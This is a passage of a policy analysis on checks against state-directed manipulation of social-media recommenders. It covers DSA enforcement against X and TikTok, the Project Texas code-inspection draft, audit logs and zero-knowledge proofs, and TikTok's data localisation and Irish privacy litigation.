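The Commission's case remains open. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that it was still requesting large amounts of evidence from TikTok and that other European elections might supply more. By 6 November, almost two years after the proceedings began, its enforcement list showed no preliminary finding on the Romanian election. The Commission had used the DSA to secure the evidence within 11 days of the vote, but the Constitutional Court had to decide the next day, long before anyone could have analysed that evidence.

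### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission has made the most progress enforcing duties whose breach is easy to see. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) lists the grounds: a misleading "verified" badge, a lack of transparency in X's advertising archive, and a failure to give researchers access to public data. None of these grounds required the Commission to judge what X's recommender promoted.

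X then proposed to improve its archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and drop the contract terms that forbid them to collect it automatically. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in the arrangements for auditing X's changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit. The proceedings opened in December 2023, so researchers may wait more than three years for access that the law already required.

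TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising archive by making binding promises. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok will show each advertisement in full, as it appeared in users' feeds, and update the archive faster. In October 2025 the Commission also reached a preliminary finding that TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which the company can answer before the Commission decides.

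The Commission has since turned to the recommender itself, but over its effects on health and children. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed TikTok's "highly personalised" recommender among the features that could harm users. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reported that the Commission's proposed changes included adapting the recommender and disabling infinite scroll. In July, the Commission objected that TikTok could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts to any other user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

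On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, over "rabbit holes". According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends, and the Commission thought the company had not properly assessed or reduced the danger. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

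These cases are relevant to hostile owners because the Commission is trying to hold a company responsible for what its recommender does without proving that anyone intended harm. It could try the same approach with a recommender that favors one political side, but that would be harder to defend in court. People disagree far more about what a politically balanced feed looks like than about whether a depressed teenager should see an endless run of videos about despair.

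The Commission has come closer to investigating political influence in the case of X's recommender. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its algorithms and demanded access to some of its technical interfaces. A year later it opened an investigation into the recommender and Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. The Commission's enforcement list shows no decision on either. An order to keep records of future changes could reveal an owner's manipulation of the recommender as it happens, provided the staff who make the changes obey it.

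### Can the duties restrain an owner who takes orders from a state?

The main objection is that the DSA relies on the company to report its own faults. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives an example from a platform under no foreign state's control. X published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026 people used the chatbot to make sexualised pictures of real people, including at least 23,000 images of children. One of the reports had acknowledged that offenders work hard to evade controls on child abuse material, but still rated the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

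Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its risk assessment because Grok is either part of X or a related system. A company that can leave out a chatbot millions of people use openly could also leave out a secret instruction from its owner. The omission became evidence against X only because the harm was far more visible than a modest political tilt would be.

Auditors are a weaker safeguard than their powers suggest, because the platform chooses and pays them. An audit firm that hopes to keep the contract for ten years has a reason not to be difficult. Under the DSA, platforms already pay the Commission an annual fee for supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income, and have no say in who supervises them. The EU could fund auditors in the same way and let the regulator appoint them. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but the auditors would still depend on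 the platform's staff to show them the right systems.

Fines raise a different problem, because the state that gives the order doesn't pay them. Suppose a company has worldwide turnover of €100 billion, so that the maximum fine is €6 billion. If its managers think there is a 5% chance that the Commission will prove a breach and impose the maximum, the expected cost is:

0.05 × €6 billion = €300 million

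That is 0.3% of one year's turnover. A government might accept a fine of that size to tip a close election in a large country, and so might managers who risked detention at home. The Commission would also be unlikely to impose the maximum. A fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, as IT-Online notes. The largest on the Commission's list so far is €550 million, for the Chinese-owned marketplace AliExpress.

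The DSA's defenders can reply that the chance of proof isn't fixed, and that the duties exist to raise it. If that chance were 30% instead of 5%, the expected fine in the example would be €1.8 billion. To hide a political order, the company would have to omit it from the risk assessment, describe the ranking falsely, mislead the auditors and falsify any data that researchers requested. Each step could itself be a breach and could involve another person who might talk. The Commission has run a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers since April 2024.

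A finding of manipulation could also do far more damage than the fine. European Interest's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act* mentions closer supervision and repeated penalties until a company complies. Proof that a Chinese-owned platform had tilted a European election could also make governments suspicious of other Chinese technology companies, and the Chinese state would have to weigh that damage to its own interests.

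This reply is persuasive about crude manipulation, such as the reported boost to Musk's posts, because any engineer involved could become a witness. It is much less persuasive about a few trusted engineers in Beijing who change one number. The compliance officers in Dublin, unaware of the order, would then sign an inaccurate risk assessment in good faith. They could not testify about the order or disclose it to auditors.

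Regulators could narrow this gap by using their existing powers to obtain more than published reports. If they got TikTok to keep tamper-proof records of every change to the ranking for European users, a small secret team would have to evade a technical control as well as a reporting duty. Because the owner writes the software, regulators would need to inspect the code, not just read risk reports, to find out whether such a control can work.

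The DSA's other advantage is that it covers every large platform, so the EU doesn't have to decide in advance which governments are hostile. The Commission has fined an American social network and two marketplaces of Chinese origin, AliExpress and Temu. If a friendly government became hostile, or pressed a platform based in its own country to favour one side abroad, the duties would already apply.

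The same breadth gives powerful governments a reason to attack the law. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the American administration to scale back enforcement, and worries that if the Commission can't secure real consequences over images of child abuse, whose illegality is barely in doubt, it will do worse with disinformation. A state that controlled a platform could apply similar pressure by threatening to retaliate against European exporters if the Commission fined the platform for a breach the state had caused.

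## Inspecting the code through a trusted partner

In a draft national security agreement of August 2022, TikTok offered to have the American company Oracle hold TikTok's source code (the text that programmers write), inspect it, and build the working app from it. ByteDance would have remained the owner. The DSA does not require such an arrangement of any platform. The US government rejected the draft, but TikTok carried out some of its terms under the name Project Texas.

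The text became public in 2024, in the court record of the challenges to PAFACA by TikTok, by a group of video creators, and by BASED Politics (2024), a nonprofit that posts political videos on the app. The record also includes sworn statements for and against the plan.

### The draft agreement

TikTok negotiated a draft agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers. The draft put the American service under a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security. Its three directors could have no ties to ByteDance, and the government had to approve them and the senior managers. Christopher Simkins, a security consultant who gave evidence for TikTok, wrote in a statement reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) that the directors would owe their legal duty to the U.S. government, not to ByteDance.

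Oracle would host the service and inspect the code. TikTok would pay for this, much as platforms pay their own auditors under the DSA, but it could not dismiss Oracle without the government's consent. Oracle could tell the government if it thought the funding was too low to do the job. Another company, the Source Code Inspector, would check Oracle's reviews, and an outside monitor and two auditors would watch the rest of the arrangement. The government could impose fines and, for certain breaches, order Oracle to stop downloads and updates of the app, a power TikTok called the "kill switch".

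### One update, from engineer to phone

Suppose ByteDance engineers in Beijing rewrite the part of the recommender that predicts whether a user will finish a video. Under the draft, the change would go through these checks before it affected an American user's feed:

1. The engineers deliver the new code to a secure site, with a list of every component and where it came from. Oracle checks the list against the files.
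2. Oracle compares the new version with the last one it reviewed, scans it with automated tools, and has people read selected parts. The Source Code Inspector checks that Oracle is doing this properly, and the government can ask for more tests.
3. Oracle and the subsidiary build the program from the inspected code in Oracle's cloud, in a system that auditors can examine. They run the result in isolation to see how it behaves.
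4. The subsidiary and Oracle release the program. ByteDance has no part in this step.
5. The recommender trains and runs in Oracle's cloud under the subsidiary's control. Oracle watches the network traffic and blocks any unexpected connection to ByteDance.
6. If staff want to promote a video by hand, the campaign gets an identification number, and the subsidiary must approve it. Oracle and the outside monitor compare promotions with TikTok's written policies.

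Building the app from the inspected code is the strongest of these checks. Without it, ByteDance could show inspectors a clean version and ship a different one. The servers that keep copies of videos close to users were an exception. They could sit outside Oracle's cloud, and if the subsidiary ran its own, Oracle could review their software while it was in use. This exception matters less for the feed because those servers deliver videos but don't choose them.

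The inspectors would mainly have been looking for sabotage. The draft agreement defined "malicious code" as code that helps someone get around the agreement, spy on users or damage a system, and did not mention political bias. Simkins wrote that the review was meant to stop anyone from secretly manipulating the recommender once it was running, not necessarily to examine how it makes its decisions. Oracle and the subsidiary would also audit the recommender against TikTok's published policies, but a modest bias might not violate any of them. If the rewritten predictor happened to underrate long, shaky videos, footage of protests would rank lower, and a reviewer would see an ordinary attempt to improve the product.

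### The size of the code

David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, gave the government's reasons for rejecting the plan. In 2022 ByteDance had told officials that TikTok's code had 2 billion lines. Newman compared this with about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years even if the code stayed the same, and ByteDance changes it regularly.

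Simkins called the comparison misleading because the total covered TikTok's servers as well as its app. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. He added that Google's code had reportedly reached 2 billion lines almost ten years earlier, and that he had set up reviews of systems at least as large as TikTok's. The draft committed Oracle to finishing its initial review in 180 days. He said Oracle could meet that deadline by scanning the code automatically, comparing open-source components with the public originals, and reading only some parts by hand. After that, reviewers would need to examine only the changes.

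A person reading 2,000 lines a day would need a million working days, or about 4,000 working years, to read 2 billion lines. Oracle's three-year estimate requires reading about 1.8 million lines a day and the 180-day commitment about 11 million, so either pace would require software to do nearly all the reading. The updates look manageable at those speeds. If 0.1% of the code changed each week, reading the 2 million changed lines would take about a day at the slower rate.

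Automated tools can scan code at that speed, and they are good at spotting known security flaws and suspicious network connections, but they are much worse at detecting that a change to a ranking model will disadvantage one side of an argument. Simkins had a good answer to the claim that 2 billion lines made any review impossible, but it mostly concerned ordinary software security.

### Heating and the engineers in China

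Newman also warned that a code review would miss any misuse of heating. He gave the example of a foreign adversary invading an American ally. The feed would look the same whether videos criticising America's ties with that ally spread because Americans liked them, because TikTok's curators thought them newsworthy, or because China had asked for them to be promoted.

Simkins replied that nobody at ByteDance could promote a video to Americans on their own, because the subsidiary had to approve each campaign and the process left records. This is a strong answer to the fear that someone in Beijing could secretly promote a video. It is a weaker answer if Beijing supplies a plausible commercial reason and an American manager approves the campaign in good faith.

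ByteDance engineers, some of them in China, would also continue to write the recommender. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that TikTok had told the court its code was so complex that a buyer would struggle to understand and run it, yet wanted the government to believe that Oracle could monitor it. Both claims can be true, because checking someone's work is usually easier than taking over the job. But an inspector who doesn't fully understand a system has to rely on explanations from its makers, who in this case would be the people under suspicion.

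### Trust and enforcement

The government's central objection was that it did not trust ByteDance. Newman wrote that officials cannot watch a company every day, so any security agreement depends partly on the company's good faith. If a Chinese investor buys a business near a military base, he wrote, the government can demand a fence, a guard, a logbook and a camera, and check them all. TikTok's permitted and forbidden activities, by contrast, would look alike from outside. The government also had few people to do the checking. Kevin Vorndran, then head of counterintelligence at the FBI, said in his statement that the bureau had no agents or analysts assigned to monitoring such agreements.

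Newman cited several reasons for the distrust. In 2022, the year TikTok set up the American subsidiary, Forbes reported that ByteDance employees had tracked journalists through their internet addresses, and the company fired four internal auditors over it. Newman had also read reports of interviews in which people who knew TikTok's operations described a tool on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, that could suppress content when users wrote certain words. Some of its rules applied only in China, but others might have applied elsewhere. In 2022 TikTok was investigating whether anyone had ever used them in the United States.

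The interviews are weak evidence that TikTok censored Americans, because Newman summarised them without naming the witnesses and didn't say what TikTok's investigation found. But they do suggest that an inspector should check TikTok's internal tools as well as its code, since a list of suppressed words in one of those tools may never appear in the code that an outside reviewer receives.

Simkins answered that the misconduct happened before anyone had signed the agreement, so it could not show that the agreement would fail. He also asked why the government could not rely on Oracle even if it distrusted ByteDance and the subsidiary. Newman's statement contains a partial answer, which is that even an honest Oracle would know nothing of ByteDance's conversations with Chinese officials, and so could see that an update had arrived but not why someone had written it.

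The two men were partly answering different questions. Simkins thought the agreement would reduce the risk enough "if implemented as written". The government doubted that the company would implement it that way, or that anyone would notice if it didn't.

They also disagreed about the power to suspend the service. Newman wrote that it covered only a short list of breaches, most of them obvious, such as blocking an inspection or releasing unreviewed code. The list did not include concern about the recommender's behaviour, and ByteDance could contest each step towards a suspension. Simkins replied that if ByteDance withheld its code, for example because China forbade the export, the government could cut off the app. Such a power deters open defiance much better than it deters a quiet change in the ranking, because the government has to discover a breach before it can act.

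On 6 March 2023 officials told ByteDance that the draft was not enough and that they saw no workable solution except a sale.

### Why the appeals court deferred

When TikTok challenged PAFACA, it presented the draft as a milder alternative to a forced sale. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the draft would reduce the government's concerns "to some extent", but treated most of the dispute as a matter of judgement rather than fact. The government did not deny that Oracle could use standard review methods or that the draft set a 180-day deadline, but it thought the review would still be inadequate. The judges said that courts should not replace the government's assessment of a national security risk with their own.

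The judges relied partly on a 2023 case in which the same court let regulators revoke the licences of Chinese-controlled telecommunications companies. Officials in that case had also said they could not reliably detect evasion by a state. The judges gave weight to the two years of negotiation over TikTok. They also worried that the draft agreement would have involved American officials in the daily running of a major platform, which could raise free-speech problems of its own.

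The ruling is therefore poor evidence about whether code inspection works. The judges never tested Oracle's methods or decided which expert was right. They said the outcome would be the same even if TikTok won every factual point.

### What reading code can show

Inspectors can fairly easily find rules written into the code. Anyone who reads X's published code can see that its defaults cut the ranking score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter. An inspector with TikTok's code could find a similar rule for videos labelled "Taiwan", if there were one. Code can also show who has permission to promote a video, what information the model receives about each user, and whether the system records changes.

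When Twitter published its code in March 2023, readers soon found a label that marked posts by Elon Musk, alongside labels for Democrats and Republicans. Engineers said the labels were only for gathering statistics, and the company deleted them. The release let outsiders ask specifically about Musk's posts, but they could not check the engineers' explanation because they could not see what staff did with the statistics.

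Twitter left out its models' training data and learned weights. Learned weights are numbers set by the training process, unlike the handful of weights in the ranking formula, which staff choose. Twitter's main ranking model had about 48 million learned weights. Nobody could find a preference for one party by reading through them, because any such preference would lie in how the numbers combine.

Live settings cause a similar problem. Many values in X's code are defaults that staff can override on the running system. The file in which a reply has 27 times the weight of a like lists the settings as of April 2023, with a note that the company adjusted them from time to time. In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in which one large neural network had replaced most of the hand-written rules. The release omitted the values of the weights in the ranking formula, so a reader can learn how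 the parts fit together but not how much a reply counts. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Oracle could have confirmed this for TikTok, because it would have built and hosted the program itself.

An inspector who has the live model can learn more by running it than by reading it. In the earlier example of an outside audit, test accounts had to watch about 156,000 videos to find 1,560 relevant ones. An inspector could instead pick 1,560 videos about Taiwan, have the model score them, and repeat the test with similar videos about another place. This takes minutes and needs no fake accounts, but the inspector still has to guess which subject to test.

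Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no practical amount of testing will find. A company would hardly need such a sophisticated method to suppress a few videos. But the proof means that tests can't fully clear a model trained by someone the inspector distrusts, so it matters a great deal who trains it.

### What stronger inspection would add

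The cheapest improvement would be a tamper-evident log of every live setting, promotion and moderation rule. The draft already required a full history of the reviewed code. A stricter version would also record each change to a ranking multiplier, with the time and the name of the person who made it. To stop anyone from editing old entries, the system gives each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous fingerprint:

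hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ is its fingerprint, and H is a function that gives a completely different result if anything in its input changes. If someone altered an entry from March, every later fingerprint would stop matching the inspector's copies.

This logging technology is mature. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. The cost is mainly storage, a small engineering team, and people to read the log. But the log records only the changes that pass through it, so the inspector must control the servers and close off other routes.

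Reproducible builds would let more than one party check that the running program came from the inspected code. Normally, two people who build a program from the same source get slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the time of day. If developers remove those differences, everyone gets an identical file and can compare fingerprints. The Source Code Inspector could then verify Oracle's build independently.

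Volunteers on the free operating system Debian have made most of its packages reproducible, so the method works at scale, but it took them years. TikTok would need a large one-off effort to clean up its build tools, followed by modest upkeep. Checking the copy on a user's phone is harder, particularly on iPhones, because Apple encrypts the apps it distributes. The method also can't verify the learned weights. ByteDance engineers have described a recommender that updates parts of its model every few minutes, so the model can change even while the program still matches the inspected code exactly.

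To deal with that, the inspector could take control of training. Under the draft, the recommender would train in Oracle's cloud under the subsidiary's control, but ByteDance would still write the training code. Under a stronger arrangement, the inspector would approve every change to the training goal, keep the raw records of what users did, and repeat some training runs to see whether they produced the same model. If an engineer had thrown away half the likes on one side's videos, the repeated run would produce a different model, and the engineer would have to explain why.

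This would cost far more than logging. Repeating one training run in ten would raise the computing bill for training by about a tenth, and the inspector would need recommender specialists, whom platforms pay very well. Technology companies use these methods routinely, but no regulator is known to have used them on a platform of TikTok's size. The joint venture has since taken over responsibility for the American recommender, with Oracle as its security partner. Repeated runs also rarely match exactly, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying order. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, and a careful engineer could try to hide a small bias among them.

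### Proving which model produced a feed

A company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a declared model produced a particular feed, without revealing the model or the user's data. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) explains that such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Formally, given a public input x and a relation R, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which (x, w) belongs to R.

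For a recommender, x would contain the feed and a fingerprint of the model that the company declared to the regulator. The secret w would contain the model's weights and the user's history. The relation would require that the weights match the fingerprint and that running the model on this history produces exactly this feed. If an employee secretly substituted a different model for one evening, the company could not produce a valid proof.

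Researchers have built such systems for several kinds of model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists systems for image-recognition networks and language models, and others that prove how a model was trained. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which cites Twitter's released algorithm, is about using proofs to audit models that their owners want to keep secret. No large platform is known to use such proofs for its feeds.

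The main obstacle is the computing needed to produce proofs. A modern proof is quick to check, but producing one has typically taken thousands of times as much computing as running the model. Suppose a machine could prove one video's score in a second. In the earlier example, 170 million Americans each watched 100 videos a day, or 17 billion in total. Proving those scores would take about 197,000 machines running around the clock. The proof would still be incomplete, because the company must also prove the scores of the videos that ranked too low to be shown.

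Random checks would cut the bill enormously. The company would record a fingerprint of every feed as it served it, and the regulator would later pick some feeds at random and demand proofs. If a fraction f of feeds did not come from the declared model, the chance that n checks would catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the owner altered 1% of feeds, checking 300 feeds would catch at least one altered feed about 95% of the time. If each check meant proving the scores of 1,000 candidate videos at one second per video, 300 checks would take one machine about 83 hours. If the owner altered only one feed in a thousand, the regulator would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of catching one. The regulator would also need users' phones to keep their own record of the feed, because otherwise the company could supply proofs for feeds that nobody had seen.

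The calculation assumes that engineers can build a proof that covers the whole recommender, including how it gathers candidate videos and any manual promotions. If the proof covered only the ranking model, the owner could remove videos about Taiwan before the ranking step and still pass.

A valid proof also doesn't show whether the declared model is fair. Suppose the company truthfully tells the regulator that it has retrained its recommender to favour uplifting videos, and protest footage is ranked lower as a result. The log would be complete, the build and the repeated training run would match, and every proof would be valid. The inspector would still have to judge whether the company had made a business decision or carried out an order.

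## Keeping users' data in the country

Data localisation is a requirement or promise to keep users' data in their own country or region and to restrict access from abroad. Its main aim is to prevent surveillance, which was also a major concern for the US Supreme Court when it upheld PAFACA. Governments and companies sometimes also present it as a way to prevent manipulation of the feed, but it is much less suitable for that purpose.

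### What localisation controls

A localisation scheme can restrict where a company stores data, who can query them, and what may leave the country. Where the data are stored determines which country's police can seize the servers. Query rules determine whether an engineer in Beijing can look up a user whose records are in Dublin. Rules on what may leave can cover individual records, statistical totals and trained models.

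None of these rules determines how the feed ranks videos. Suppose ByteDance wanted to halve the ranking scores of videos about Taiwan for users in Germany. Its engineers could send servers in Europe a classifier to identify those videos and an instruction to multiply their scores by 0.5. The servers would apply both to European data without sending any personal data abroad, so a monitor watching for data exports would see nothing wrong.

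The table shows the risk that remains in each combination, where "home" means the users' own country or region.

| | Ranking controlled at home | Ranking controlled abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Data at home, closed to foreign staff** | Leaks, dishonest insiders and outside manipulation | The owner can still tilt the feed, and can use the data to target users without exporting them |
| **Data abroad, or open to foreign staff** | A foreign state could spy on users, or use the data to plan outside manipulation, but could not order a change to the ranking | Both surveillance and owner manipulation |

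### Project Clover

Through its European programme, Project Clover, TikTok is trying to move from the bottom right of the table to the top right. TikTok's *Project Clover update* (2025) put the programme's cost at €12 billion over ten years. By default, TikTok now stores European users' data in a separate "enclave" spread across data centres in Norway, Ireland and the United States. The Next Web (2026) reported that two Finnish centres, one due by the end of 2026 and the other in 2027, were meant to help remove the data from American sites.

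Access to the enclave passes through security gateways. In *Project Clover*, a note to the Danish parliament, TikTok said that the British cybersecurity firm NCC Group would help manage these gateways, monitor requests for access and enforce the rules. NCC also checks data flows and reports anomalies. Because TikTok chose NCC, the arrangement shares some of the weakness of company-appointed auditors under the DSA.

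The gateways block employees in China from what TikTok calls restricted data, such as phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). But some staff in China could still remotely access public data, statistical summaries and data that the platform needs to operate globally, according to the Irish High Court judgment in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2025). TikTok said that it had pseudonymised all of this data, replacing identifying details with codes, and that nobody in China could work out who the users were.

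Pseudonyms protect people against surveillance much better than they protect a feed against manipulation. To rank videos, a model needs a record that the same user watched four protest videos to the end, but not the user's name. TikTok's summary of Clover also lists no control over the recommender. Project Texas went further by including code inspection.

### The Irish decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets companies send personal data abroad if the data remain about as well protected as they would be in Europe. The European Commission has approved some countries as meeting this standard, but not China. To send data there, a company can instead sign a standard contract with the recipient. Since those contracts don't bind the Chinese authorities, the company also has to assess Chinese law and add whatever protection is missing.

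Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, supervises TikTok for the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In September 2021 it began investigating access by staff in China to data that TikTok then stored in the United States and Singapore. In May 2025 it fined the company €485 million over the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them properly (Data Protection Commission, 2025). It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it brought them into line with the law within six months. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the case as the first enforcement action over international transfers to concern remote access rather than storage.

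TikTok argued that Chinese authorities could not compel access to data stored outside China, even while someone in China was viewing it. A law professor who gave evidence for the regulator disagreed, and TikTok's experts disputed the professor's reading. TikTok's head of digital rights swore that no Chinese authority had ever asked the company for European users' data. The regulator did not find that any had, but it did find that TikTok had failed to show that the data was adequately protected. It pointed out that the company's own assessment had identified Chinese anti-terrorism and counter-espionage laws that fell short of European standards.

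This decision is useful against a hostile state because it puts the burden of proof on the company. The regulator did not have to prove that China had taken any data, or even study Chinese law itself, because a gap in the company's assessment was enough to rule against it. A comparable rule for ranking would bar staff within a hostile government's reach from changing a feed until the company had shown that the government could not direct them. That rule would be far easier to enforce than a ban on state-ordered manipulation, though it would come close to requiring a different owner.

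### Data on Chinese servers

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store Europeans' data in China. In February 2025 it discovered that it had, and it told the regulator that spring. The data were in OnCall, an internal helpdesk hosted in China. Support agents were supposed to summarise technical problems in a free text box, but they sometimes typed in users' personal data. According to Mulcahy, only a small number of cases involved European users, and TikTok moved the data out of China after finding them.

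This looks like carelessness, and it probably exposed far less than the remote access that TikTok had acknowledged. But it shows how data can get around a gateway, because a control on database queries can't stop an authorised employee in Europe from copying a result into another program. It also shows how much the regulator had relied on what TikTok told it, since the inquiry had run for more than three years before TikTok corrected the record.

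The Data Protection Commission reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it opened a second inquiry in response. The inquiry began in July 2025 and has included an inspection at TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### The appeals

The transfers have continued while TikTok challenges the first decision. In November 2025 the High Court suspended the order to stop them. As a condition, TikTok had to tell its users about the regulator's decision in plain language, Irish Legal News reported in *High Court*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in April 2026 that the Supreme Court had agreed to leave the suspension in place. The High Court had considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok almost impossible to quantify.

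On 3 June 2026 Mulcahy (2026), in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*, upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law but cancelled the orders to change its conduct. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law. It had also given no reasons for concluding that Clover's pseudonymisation made no difference to the orders. The regulator must now decide again what TikTok has to do.

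Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* that TikTok can keep moving data to China while the regulator reconsiders. At the end of June, the regulator said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue new sanctions (The News International, *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review*, 2026). Mulcahy (2026) dealt with the administrative fines in a separate judgment, delivered on 30 June.

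Irish privacy fines become payable only after a court confirms them. The Irish Times calculated in *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) that companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion the regulator had imposed. The inquiry into TikTok began more than five years ago, and no order to stop the transfers is in force. This delay would have given a state plenty of time to use the data before a particular election.

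### How ByteDance staff traced journalists

ByteDance's tracking of journalists in 2022 is the best evidence that who can access data matters more than where it is stored. The US government gave the tracking as one reason for distrusting the company. To find out who had leaked company information to the press, members of the internal audit team obtained TikTok data on at least two journalists and some people connected to them. They compared IP addresses to see whether the journalists had been in the same places as ByteDance employees. An IP address gives only a rough location, and the search did not identify the leakers.

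When Forbes first reported the plan that October, ByteDance denied using TikTok to monitor journalists. In December it admitted that employees had done so. It dismissed four employees, two in China and two in the United States. There is no sign that a government was involved. The company was using its users' data to protect its own secrets, but the same access would have helped a state looking for a dissident's contacts.

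The location of the servers did not prevent this, because the employees could query them from elsewhere. Clover now closes IP addresses to staff in China, which would make it harder to repeat the search from Beijing but might not have stopped the two employees in the United States. To guard against such insiders, a company needs to limit access by job as well as by country, and have someone outside the audit team read the logs of who looked up whom.

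### Using data to influence people

A state could use personal data to decide which message to send to whom. Suppose half the population responds best to an argument about cost and the other half to one about security. The right argument changes the minds of 3% of those who see it, and the wrong one 1%. If the state guesses each person's type correctly with probability q, the share it persuades is:

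share persuaded = 3% × q + 1% × (1 − q)

Guessing at random (q = 0.5) persuades 2%. Data that allowed correct guesses 80% of the time would raise this to 2.6%, and perfect knowledge to 3%. The percentages are invented, and data would give no advantage if one argument worked best on everybody. In the example, data make a campaign more effective, but it would have most of its effect without them.

Localisation would lower q for a campaign outside the platform, such as text messages or advertisements on another site, because the state could not match its messages to people's viewing histories. It would hardly lower q for a campaign inside the platform, because a recommender in Norway already has the data and uses it to sort people by what they respond to. The owner could upload both arguments as videos and use the recommender to find the audience for each.

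The state would also want to learn which arguments work. A platform can show two versions of a video to 100,000 people each and compare what they do next, such as whether they follow the account that posted it. The comparison produces a few totals, which a rule against exporting individual records would not block. Under Clover, staff in China can still see statistical summaries. However, what people watch and follow is an imperfect guide to whether they have changed their minds.

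### What a trained model knows

In *Who Gets the Algorithm?* (2023), Weifeng Zhong, an economist then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, takes this argument further. Zhong argues that a recommender trained on a population contains information about it, so whoever has the model can learn about those people without their raw data.

The argument starts from the economic idea of revealed preference. If a shopper consistently chooses apples over oranges and oranges over strawberries, an observer can describe the shopper's tastes with a mathematical formula. TikTok shows one video at a time, and how long a user watches each one reveals their preferences in a similar way. After enough videos, Zhong writes, the system may be able to infer a user's religion or which political issues motivate them. Propagandists could then use what the model has learned to design messages for news sites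 and other platforms, even if they could no longer alter TikTok's feed.

If a recommender model is sent abroad, the amount of user information that goes with it depends on which part of the model is sent. A recommender typically learns a list of numbers for each user and a much larger set of numbers that it applies to everybody. Each user's list is close to a personal profile, while the shared set records general patterns, for example that people who watch farming videos also tend to finish videos about fuel prices. A localisation rule could keep the user lists in the country and still let the shared set leave, which would be enough to design an influence campaign.

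Keeping the whole model at home might not be enough either. Zhong points out that someone who can put questions to a model may be able to reconstruct it from the answers. In 2016 researchers copied two models hosted by Amazon in minutes, with about 2,000 questions. The principle is easy to see in a simple model that predicts a probability p from d facts about a person:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

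Each time someone chooses the facts x and sees the exact answer p, they get one equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers. With 50 facts, 51 well-chosen questions reveal the entire model. A modern recommender is far more complex, but a propagandist doesn't need a complete copy. A few thousand questions about how different groups would react to a proposed video might be enough, and they would look much like an engineer's routine tests.

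Zhong also says that ByteDance has already given its "secret sauce" to the Chinese state, because in 2022 it shared details of its algorithms with regulators under a Chinese law on recommenders. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ByteDance runs Douyin in China, not TikTok, and a description of an algorithm is different from a model trained on Americans' data.

The larger uncertainty is how valuable the knowledge would be. Zhong gives no example of anyone using a recommender's model to plan propaganda elsewhere, and a foreign state can already learn a lot from opinion polls and public posts. The knowledge also goes out of date, which is why ByteDance updates its models so often. What a model has learned about religion or long-standing political loyalties would last longer, though. Retraining the American recommender on American data, as the joint venture has promised to do, does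 not erase any copy that ByteDance kept.

### What stricter localisation would change

TikTok's evidence in the Irish case suggests that a strict rule could affect the recommender indirectly. The company said that to end all access from China to Europeans' personal data, it would have to move thousands of jobs out of China and would not return to full capacity until 2029. An accountant it hired estimated $1.7 billion in lost profit in Europe and $3.1 billion in extra staff costs elsewhere. The regulator's expert questioned the method, but Mulcahy accepted that the costs would be very large.

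If engineers who work on the recommender were among those who moved, Chinese police could pressure fewer of them. That would be a gain, though an expensive and incidental one. Engineers who stayed in China could still write ranking code using artificial data and send it to Europe, unless another rule stopped them. Localisation can make it much harder for a state to spy on a platform's users if someone enforces the limits on access, but it leaves the owner free to change what those users see.

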